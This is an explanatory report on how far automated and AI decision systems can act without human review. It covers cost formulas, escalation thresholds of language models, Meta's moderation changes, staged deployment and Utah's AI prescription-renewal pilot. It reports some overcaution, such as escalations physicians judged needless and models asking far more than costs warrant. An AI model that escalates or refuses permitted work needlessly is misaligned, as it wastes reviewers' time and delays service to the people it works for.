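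One loss cannot support that conclusion. The left side of the formula is an average over many deployments, including those that went well, but $440 million is what Knight lost on the one that failed. Knight could have lost the same amount that day even if only one deployment in 1,000 went wrong. The same method applied to an uneventful day would give a failure probability of zero. Using the SEC's figure of $460 million, it gives a probability of 1.02, which is impossible.

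The paper's estimates of what Knight could have saved have the same weakness. Srivastava and Sah calculate that more oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Both figures depend on the assumed exposure, and the first also depends on the 0.98. Stronger controls could well have prevented most of the loss, but the evidence for this is the SEC's account of the missing controls, not the paper's calculation.

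### The cheapest unreviewed share

A different formula sets the harm from errors against the cost of review. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as:

T(*a*) = c_r × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a* × (1 + β*a*)

Here c_r is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when errors do not spread, and β describes how much worse each unreviewed action becomes when many others are also unreviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues call this a conceptual model and point out that nobody has estimated its parameters.

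If β is zero, the cost is a straight line, and the best choice is always one of its ends. The organisation should review everything if *h* is greater than c_r and nothing if it is smaller. If β is positive, the line becomes a curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the cheapest unreviewed share:

*a*\* = (c_r − *h*) / (2β*h*)

If the result is above 1, full autonomy is cheapest, and if it is below 0, the organisation should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues use β = 1.5. In their low-stakes example they describe the harm as a third of the review cost and give the best *a* as 0.78. A third would give 0.67, so they appear to have used 0.3. The table shows the costs for that case, for their medium-stakes case of 0.8, and for a ratio of 0.2, all in units of one review:

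| Harm relative to review cost | Best *a* | Cost if *a* = 0 | Cost at best *a* | Cost if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

In the low-stakes case, stopping at the best *a* saves only about 0.02 of the cost of a review compared with full autonomy. If a review costs $4, the saving is 9 cents per action, and the organisation could easily spend more than that deciding which actions to review. The curve matters far more when *h* is only a little below c_r. When *h*/c_r is 0.8, someone who ignored the spread of errors would recommend full autonomy and expect a cost of 0.80, but the formula gives 2.00.

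In the book, Darapaneni and colleagues write that when harm is below the cost of review and errors spread, some autonomy is worthwhile but full autonomy is not. The first row shows that, under their formula, this holds only if the harm is large enough. With β = 1.5, full autonomy has the lowest cost whenever *h* is no more than a quarter of c_r.

The formula cannot be evidence that real costs curve this way, because Darapaneni and colleagues built the curve into it with the term β*a*. It also treats all actions as alike and reviewers as infallible. Blocking a flagged payment without review causes about $43 of wrongful blocking on average, while a review costs $4, so under the formula the payment company would review every flag. But it could save $1,700 by leaving its 70 most suspicious flags unreviewed.

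### When reviewers cannot keep up

Another simplification in T(*a*) is that every review costs the same. A busy analyst makes each case wait behind the others, so one more review delays all those that follow. Suppose that an analyst can review ten flags an hour on average and the software raises ten an hour, with both varying at random. A standard queueing formula gives the average time from flag to decision as 1 / (reviews possible per hour − flags sent per hour):

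| Flags that skip review | Flags sent to the analyst per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10 hours |
| 10% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 50% | 5 | 12 minutes |

Raising the unreviewed share from 1% to 10% saves nine hours per flag, but raising it to 50% saves only another 48 minutes. If no flags skipped review, the queue would grow without limit. The cost of delay therefore falls steeply when an overloaded organisation first extends autonomy, then levels off. The steep early drop can hide the cost of extra errors at first, as can starting with easy cases.

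Wang and Rachev (2026) model such a queue mathematically in *Operating Imperfect AI*. The software gives each case a risk score and either decides it or sends it to an expert. In their model, it should send a case only if the expected cost of deciding automatically is at least the expert's fee plus the cost of the delay that the case adds for the rest of the queue. They assume that the cost of waiting rises at least in proportion to the backlog, so the software should decide riskier cases by itself as the backlog grows. The share of cases that go unreviewed therefore rises on busy days instead of staying at a level that a manager set in advance.

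The software's accuracy also changes over time in this model, for instance when fraudsters adopt new methods. When accuracy falls, the software should send more cases to experts, as long as the added risk of errors outweighs the added pressure on the queue. But some cases are too risky to automate, and there may be more of them than the experts can handle. Suppose that an expert can review ten cases an hour and must see six in normal times and 16 when the software is performing badly. If bad periods make up 30% of the time, the average is nine an hour, and the expert can eventually catch up. If they make up half of the time, the average is 11. Wang and Rachev prove that when the average exceeds the experts' capacity, under any rule for sharing out the work, either the queue grows indefinitely or the software decides cases that exceed the organisation's safety limit.

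Crossing this limit could look like a sudden increase in the cost of errors, even though nobody had changed the system's formal authority. The result is theoretical, and real reviewers may respond to a backlog by working faster and checking less. The organisation would then keep its queue and official review rate under control but catch a smaller share of errors.

### What experiments have measured

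All these curves come from formulas or invented figures, and experiments offer only indirect evidence about the real curve. In 2014, human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, mostly in simulated work such as monitoring a process or controlling aircraft. They ranked each experiment's setups from less to more automated and calculated the correlation between rank and people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

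More automation correlated with better performance when the automation worked (0.51). When it failed and people had to take over, more automation correlated with worse performance (−0.34) and a poorer understanding of the situation (−0.29). These losses seemed most likely where automation had moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action, which is the boundary between "informs" and "recommends" on the five-step scale. People may therefore lose some of their ability to correct a system long before it can act without them.

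That is some evidence for a jump, but not for its size. Ranks show which arrangement has more automation but not how much more, so we can't use them to tell a straight line from a curve that rises throughout. The experiments measured performance, not the cost of errors, and several found no loss when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

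Two other works from 2014 suggest that attention may change abruptly between neighbouring levels of autonomy. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, compares cars that control only their speed and distance with cars that drive themselves for longer periods. It found that the driver's role differs markedly between the two, because drivers must still watch the road in the first but can turn to other tasks in the second. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but the pilot controlled weapon release than when the computer did everything. A slower response makes errors more harmful when time is short, as it was in Tempe, but neither work estimates how much more harmful.

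No published study appears to have measured the cost of errors at several levels of autonomy in the same working system. Darapaneni and colleagues list the harm per unreviewed action and the rate at which errors spread among the open research questions. Srivastava and Sah propose collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, along with the number of deployments in which nothing went wrong. Without that number, a high count of incidents among autonomous systems could simply mean that many such systems are in use.

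YouTube's removals and Michigan's fraud findings come closest to a measurement of this relation, but each compares only two arrangements, which also differed in ways other than autonomy. To test for linearity, a study would have to hold those other differences constant and cover at least three levels of autonomy, since a straight line fits any two points.

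## When a system should act, ask or hold back

The payment company can give its software more autonomy over some payments than others. The software could block the most suspicious payments by itself, let the safest ones through and hand the rest to an analyst. Handing over a single decision like this is called escalation. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how sure the software is and how much the analyst's help costs.

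### The price of asking

The standard rule comes from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts items into classes. Chow let the machine leave an item unclassified, or "reject" it. Rejecting more items reduces the machine's mistakes, but somebody has to deal with the rejected items.

Let *q* be the probability that the system's preferred action is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of asking a person (*l* for labour). Assume that right actions cost nothing and that the person always knows the answer. Then:

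- Expected cost of acting alone = (1 − *q*) × c_w
- Cost of asking = c_l

Acting alone is cheaper when *q* > 1 − c_l / c_w.

If asking is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the system should act alone only when it is more than 80% sure. For a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as three bands. In this example, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and asks in between. If asking is at least half as bad as a mistake, the middle band disappears, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

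The payment company's two errors have different costs, so each edge of the middle band needs its own sum. If *p* is the probability of fraud, letting a payment through costs 500*p* on average, blocking it costs 60 × (1 − *p*), and a review costs $4:

| Probability of fraud | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | Let the payment through |
| 0.8% to 93.3% | Ask the analyst |
| Above 93.3% | Block without asking |

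At a 50% chance of fraud, for example, letting the payment through would cost $250 on average, blocking it $30 and asking $4.

With no analyst to ask, the software should block every payment above 10.7%. With an analyst, it should ask about payments between 10.7% and 93.3% instead of blocking them, and about payments between 0.8% and 10.7% instead of passing them. A company that sends the analyst only the payments its software already flags gets only the first of these benefits.

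### When the reviewer is wrong or busy

Real analysts make mistakes, and those mistakes add to the cost of asking. Suppose that the analyst wrongly blocks 10% of the honest payments and releases 10% of the frauds, as in the earlier examples. Asking then costs 4 + 0.1 × 60 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × 500 × *p*, or 10 + 44*p*. A backlog also makes asking more expensive, since customers have to wait. The table shows how the middle band changes:

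| Reviewer | Ask when the probability of fraud is |
|---|---|
| Always right, $4 a review | 0.8% to 93.3% |
| Always right, but delay raises the cost to $20 | 4.0% to 66.7% |
| Wrong on 10% of honest payments and 10% of frauds, $4 | 2.2% to 48.1% |
| The same, but releases 20% of frauds | 2.5% to 32.5% |
| Wrong on 10% of each, and delay raises the cost to $20 | 5.7% to 32.7% |

Most of the narrowing happens at the top, because an analyst who reviews a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent has little to add and may release it by mistake. This is why the company saved money earlier by blocking the 70 most suspicious flagged payments without review. On average, frauds made up 14% of the other 208 flagged payments but 71% of these 70, well above 48.1%.

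These calculations assume that the analyst is equally reliable at every probability. But payments that are hard for the software to judge may also be hard for the analyst, in which case asking would help least where the software is least certain. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, therefore base the decision to ask on the helper as well as the agent. They estimate the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output, and prove that the agent should ask when this probability is above a threshold. An agent that is only 60% sure should therefore not ask someone who would make the same mistake. The rule keeps requests to a minimum while limiting how often the agent goes without help that would have made a difference.

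An agent can learn whether help would have mattered only by getting it. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose therefore asks for help in a small random share of cases even when it seems unnecessary, and uses the results to adjust its threshold. They tested it with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. On their own, the models were poor judges of when to ask. A version of the algorithm that learned from earlier requests asked less often than the models in all 12 combinations of model and task, without missing more of the useful help. The models were small or are now dated. The help consisted of extra information, database queries or hints from a stronger reasoner, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with tired human reviewers.

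### How readily language models ask

An agent built on a language model inherits that model's tendency to ask or to act on its own. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this tendency in eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve applications, whether readers would find Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

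For each case, the prompt included a rule of thumb and how often it was right, for instance that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. By varying the accuracy of the rule of thumb, the researchers found the level at which each model would ask half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below works backwards from 1 − c_l / c_w to the costs for which that threshold would be right:

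| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

If a model's threshold is over 100%, the straight line fitted to its choices implies that it would ask more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the thresholds. GPT-5-nano is far more cautious than GPT-5-mini, a larger model in the same family, but the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one.

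The models were not given the costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. In the payment example, a wrongful block costs 15 times as much as a review, so the right threshold for blocking is 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick would be close to that by chance, whereas GPT-5-mini would block many payments that it should have referred to the analyst. If the company replaced one model with the other, it would change its software's autonomy without changing its formal permissions.

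DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice between acting and asking:

| | No cost given | Cost given | More reasoning, no cost | More reasoning and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

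In the first and third columns, the models weren't told the cost used to score them, so poor results there are unsurprising. Comparing the second and fourth columns is more useful. Stating the cost barely helped the Qwen model until it could also reason at length before choosing. Even then, it made the higher-cost choice about one time in five.

Further training seemed to solve the problem. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples of taking the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of a mistake and comparing it with the cost of asking. Afterwards, the model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases, including choices about films, which the training had left out.

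However, the prompt was still supplying the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on the two sets of cases they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate its own reliability and made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When a mistake was 50 times as bad as asking, this did no harm, because the right threshold is 98% and any such figure leads to the same choice. When a mistake was only four times as bad, the model chose correctly just 48% to 68% of the time.

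### Calibration

Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that when a system assigns a 90% probability to its answers, for example, about 90% of them are right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy by leaving out the accuracy figure and measuring how often they asked. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). This measure is indirect because it assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the figure. Averages also hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence in its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

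The harm done by poor calibration depends on where the thresholds are. Suppose the payment software overstates every probability of fraud by ten percentage points. It then blocks payments by itself when the true probability is only 85%, which costs $9 on average, while a review would cost $4. It also sends the analyst every payment it would otherwise have let through, because even a payment with no chance of fraud scores above the 0.8% threshold. If it understates the probability by ten points instead, it lets through payments with a 10% chance of fraud, at an average cost of $50 each.

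*Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between mistakes and rejected items when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. These errors matter only if they move a case across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system with a threshold of 80% makes the same decision whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

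The payment company should therefore check calibration near 0.8% and 93.3%. The lower edge is hard to check because frauds are rare there. In 1,000 payments, the company would expect five frauds if the true rate were 0.5% and ten if it were 1%, so it would need thousands of payments to tell the two rates apart reliably. At the upper edge, the company blocks payments without review and learns little about whether they were fraudulent unless customers complain. It could find out by sending a random few of them to the analyst, as in Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm.

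The six small models that Yamin and colleagues tested had a different fault. Before training, each contradicted its own stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions when it answered without working through the problem. The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its earlier probability with the action implied by that probability and the two costs. When the examples also showed the calculation, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases worded in familiar ways. The trained models still had difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of payoff, and three of them did worse on these than their untrained versions had done when told to reason step by step.

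This method does not need an accuracy figure in the prompt, because the model supplies its own probability. But the training never compares that probability with the actual outcome, so a trained model could be perfectly consistent and still badly overconfident.

### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require more confidence before removing posts. It had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned off some that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

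Meta continued to search for illegal and very harmful content. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report a post before it acted. This difference fits the threshold formula, since a more harmful miss justifies acting on weaker evidence. But waiting for a report is different from asking a reviewer, because the post stays up at least until someone sees and reports it. Meta also used language models to remove posts from reviewers' queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules, which left reviewers more time for doubtful ones.

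The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned that Meta's enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence (*More Transparency and Less Spin*, 2025). The digital-rights group EFF (2025) was more sympathetic and welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions uniformly, not only on contentious political topics in the US.

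Meta has since published figures on both errors. For missed cases, it estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content breaking a given rule. The table follows one category on Facebook:

| Period | Mistaken removals, according to Meta | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | One or two in ten removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | About 0.09% |
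| April–June 2025 | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Increased |
| July–September 2025 | About one in ten removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief rise due to a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | About 9% of removals worldwide | 0.20–0.21% |

The drop in mistakes in the US doesn't show that Meta's systems became better at telling good posts from bad. A company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes even if each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Those figures are worldwide, so we can't tell from them how much of the US improvement came from removing fewer posts.

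The change also let more harmful content through, at least at first. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed that quarter's rise in violent and graphic content to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes, and said Meta had taken steps to limit the rise. The prevalence of this content roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, but some of that increase came from changes in measurement. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed most of a further rise to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, while the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributed the most recent rise to real-world events. Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which makes the later figures harder to interpret.

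The figures for mistaken removals also have weaknesses. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people recheck a sample of the removed posts and sometimes get it wrong, and that the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement. The measure excludes posts that stayed up.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's standard reporting tool on 150 accounts and 103 posts that its researchers considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, or under 8% of the total, and in 20 cases replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report (Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026)). The researchers chose the items and judged them by their own standards, so the results can't be used to estimate how many violations Instagram misses. But they cast doubt on whether user reports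 can replace automatic detection, because reports achieve little if nobody has time to read them.

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better model can reduce both. In March 2026, Meta claimed that its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes (San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*). In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while the overall share of correct removals stayed at about 91%. Meta credited language models for the drop in prevalence.

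Some Meta employees told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that the company had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, that its AI often removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision. Meta replied that in internal tests, its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and caught 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no description of how Meta had run the tests or which languages they covered. Even if Meta is right about the error rate, the average mistake may now do more harm because it lasts longer. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, recommended more effective appeals for disabled accounts, with human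 review of the hard cases.

### Costs that nobody has agreed on

Meta has not published figures for how bad it considers removing a post wrongly or leaving a harmful one up, but any threshold for removal implies a ratio between the two. If a system cannot refer posts to a person and removes them only when it is more than 90% sure they are harmful, its operator is treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as leaving a harmful post up. Critics could therefore accept all of Meta's accuracy figures and still object to the ratio its threshold implies.

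Rough cost estimates are often good enough when the system can ask a person. If a wrongful block costs $120 rather than the estimated $60, the threshold for blocking without review rises only from 93.3% to 96.7%, and the analyst still sees nearly all the same payments. Without an analyst, the threshold for blocking rises from 10.7% to 19.4%, so a system using the $60 estimate blocks every payment in between when it should allow them.

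Having no estimate at all is a bigger problem, and an automated system may not detect it. When Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs in half of their cases, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases when answering directly. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five, but the trained models still often misapplied the costs when both were present. The best results came from having one model check that both costs were present and pass only the complete cases to a second model, which made the decision. This arrangement handled 88% to 99% of all cases correctly for five of the six models.

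Designers can also set limits instead of assigning costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that needs no figure for the cost of an error. It sets two separate limits on the share of cases the system may leave undecided, then looks for the thresholds that best distinguish the two classes. Kiyani and colleagues likewise limit the share of useful help that an agent may miss, without assigning a cost to missing it.

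Even with good estimates, someone must decide whose costs should count. Suppose again that the payment company bears only $20 of the $60 cost of a wrongful block and its customer bears the rest. If the company considers only its own costs, it should block without review when the chance of fraud is above 80%, because 1 − 4/20 is 0.8. At an 85% chance of fraud, blocking without review costs the company $3 on average, less than the $4 review, but it costs the company and the customer $9 combined. The company would therefore ask for review too rarely, even though it applied Chow's rule correctly.

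Adding everyone's costs together would correct this, but small savings for thousands of cardholders can then outweigh a serious loss to one person whose rent payment fails. A limit on wrongful blocks would give that person some protection, however much the company saved elsewhere. But if the company chooses the limit alone, it has reason to set it where its own costs are lowest.

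## Introducing autonomy in stages

If the payment company doesn't know how much a wrongful block harms its customers, it can find out by letting the software block a few payments. In staged deployment, an organisation applies this approach to a whole system, increasing the system's autonomy one step at a time and only when evidence from the previous step supports it.

The case for introducing autonomy in stages has four premises: nobody knows beforehand what errors will cost, early stages reveal those costs, early errors do less damage, and the organisation can undo a stage that goes badly. Suppose the company thinks a wrongful block is equally likely to cost $15 or $60. Over 10,000 payments, dropping the analyst who rechecks flags would save the company about $2,400 if a wrongful block costs $15 and lose it about $5,600 if one costs $60. The expected result is a loss of about $1,600, so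 the company should keep the analyst.

It could instead let a random tenth of the flags block payments without review for one batch of 10,000. The expected loss is only about $160. If blocks turn out to cost $15, the company can drop the analyst and save $2,400 on every later batch. If they cost $60, it goes back to full review, having lost about $560.

The calculation changes if any premise is false. A company that already knows the cost has no reason to run a trial. If customers with blocked cards leave without complaining, the company pays for the trial and learns little. If it has already let its analysts go, it can't return to full review. The trial is cheap only because it blocks fewer people, and each customer blocked during it loses as much as one blocked later.

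### The usual stages

Most plans follow some version of this sequence:

| Stage | Who decides | What the organisation can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs unseen | People who don't see the output | How often the system disagrees with them |
| Advises | People who do see it | How they use the advice |
| Acts on approval | A person, on the system's proposal | Which proposals people refuse |
| Acts, with later sampling | The system | The error rate in the sample, and what the actions lead to |
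| Acts alone | The system | What complaints and accidents bring to light |

In the first stage, which engineers call shadow mode, the software's output has no effect. This carries almost no risk, but it can't show how people will behave once they see the output, or what happens to a customer whose payment the software blocks.

An organisation can also widen autonomy by type of case, starting with small payments or low-risk drugs, or by volume, as in the trial above. A random tenth of all flags resembles the rest, so it is a better test of how the system will handle them than a set of easy cases, which reveals little about performance on hard ones.

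### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system errs with probability ε in each case, independently of the others. The chance of *n* cases without an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean cases | Error rates ruled out | Errors still plausible in the next 100,000 cases |
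|---|---|---|
| 250 | Above 1.2% | Up to 1,200 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | Up to 300 |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | Up to 30 |

A single error in the record raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so 250 cases with one error rule out only rates above 1.9%.

Whether 250 clean cases are enough depends on how much harm an error does. If wrongly blocking a payment costs $60, an error rate of 1.2% costs at most 72 cents per honest payment, which the company might accept. If an error could kill a patient, 250 clean cases would be nowhere near enough. The rule also doesn't estimate how bad the first error will be.

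Cases are also not always independent or evenly spread. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) examined how much autonomy a company's old records could support before any agent starts work. It used a log of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, with 42 kinds of action such as recording an invoice or removing a payment block. Distinguishing situations by the type of item, the sum involved and whether a person or a computer had acted increased their number from 42 to 668. About 1.7% of decisions then fell into combinations of situation and action with fewer than 50 precedents, and 12.5% into combinations with fewer than 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, even 50 precedents without an error rule out only error rates above 6%.

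Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simple simulated agent that copied the most common past action. Its expected accuracy was, on average, within 3.4 percentage points of its measured accuracy. However, they measured accuracy as agreement with what staff had done, so an agent that repeated the staff's mistakes would have scored well.

### Driving and the 275 million miles

The same calculation calls for much more testing when the error is rare and severe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.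 One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Test drives cannot supply that much evidence, so most of it has to come from cars already carrying passengers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks for the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. By September 2025, Waymo's published total had reached about 127 million miles, still less than half of Kalra and Paddock's figure. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of driving 127 million miles without a death, so even a record with no deaths would not establish that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.

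Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can appear sooner. Using injuries as evidence about deaths assumes that the two rise and fall together. That seems reasonable for most crashes, but less so for a rare software fault that appears only at high speed. The company also has an interest in the result, although its crash reports to regulators are public and others can check the comparison.

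### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has written a sequence of stages into a contract. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, suspends some licensing rules for 12 months so that an AI system can renew prescriptions. Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to a year.

The system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and looks for a more recent prescription in an electronic records network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problems, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

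The list has about 190 drugs, or 192 according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It runs from vitamin D and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Physicians check fewer decisions, and check them later, as the pilot advances:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
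| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The largest change comes between the first two phases, although physicians review every decision in both. In phase two, a patient may collect the wrong drug before a physician reviews the prescription. Prompt review still limits the harm, because a physician who finds the mistake two days later can stop a 90-day course almost at the start. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promises review "soon after the prescription is issued", but gives no deadline.

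News accounts give different numbers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase two will check only 10% of cases. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Phase one could finish without errors but consist almost entirely of renewals for blood pressure and cholesterol tablets, and so reveal nothing about the drug on the list for irregular heartbeat.

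Doctronic's results for the first five months, as Fierce Healthcare reported them, were:

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests for which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Recommendations that the first physician accepted | 91% |
| Recommendations that the first or second physician accepted | 97% |
| Clinical escalations that physicians considered appropriate | 69% |
| Clinical escalations that physicians considered overly cautious | 31% |

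If the system looks for prescriptions that are safe to renew, a mistaken recommendation to renew is a false positive and a needless escalation is a false negative. A false negative takes some of a physician's time. A false positive could harm a patient, but only from phase two onwards, when nobody reviews the recommendation before it goes to the pharmacy.

At the same rates, the 1,000 patients in phase two would receive about 720 renewals. A first physician would have questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 would have satisfied neither physician. In phase three, physicians would sample 10% of renewals, so they would see only about a tenth of such cases. Not all of these would be dangerous, since a physician who withheld approval was asking for more information. After about three months, the status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation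 Agreement* rated the disagreements reported so far as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk and recorded no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely.

These results come from a small number of cases, which Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. The state has since begun an independent review. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objected in Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. The 3/*n* rule supports his objection, since a system that handled 250 cases without an error could still make 12,000 mistakes a year if it renewed a million prescriptions annually.

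The system must refer any complex or contradictory case to a physician, and a patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time. The conditions for returning the whole programme to full review are less clear. The agreement lists measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't specify what results would move the programme up or down a phase. The state can demand fuller reports and a plan for fixing a problem, add safeguards, or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. But without thresholds set in advance, officials will have to decide what error rate is unacceptable only after errors have occurred.

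The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer to worries about phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen when that review ended.

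Doctronic was still in phase one in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more medical pilots that Utah had announced by then, all with supervision that loosens in phases. One of them, from the company August AI, also renews prescriptions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this pilot grades its roughly 148 drugs by risk, starts with the safer ones, connects better to patients' health records and has outside evaluators. Each of these changes would make its early results a better guide to the later phases.

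### Why the evidence may not carry over

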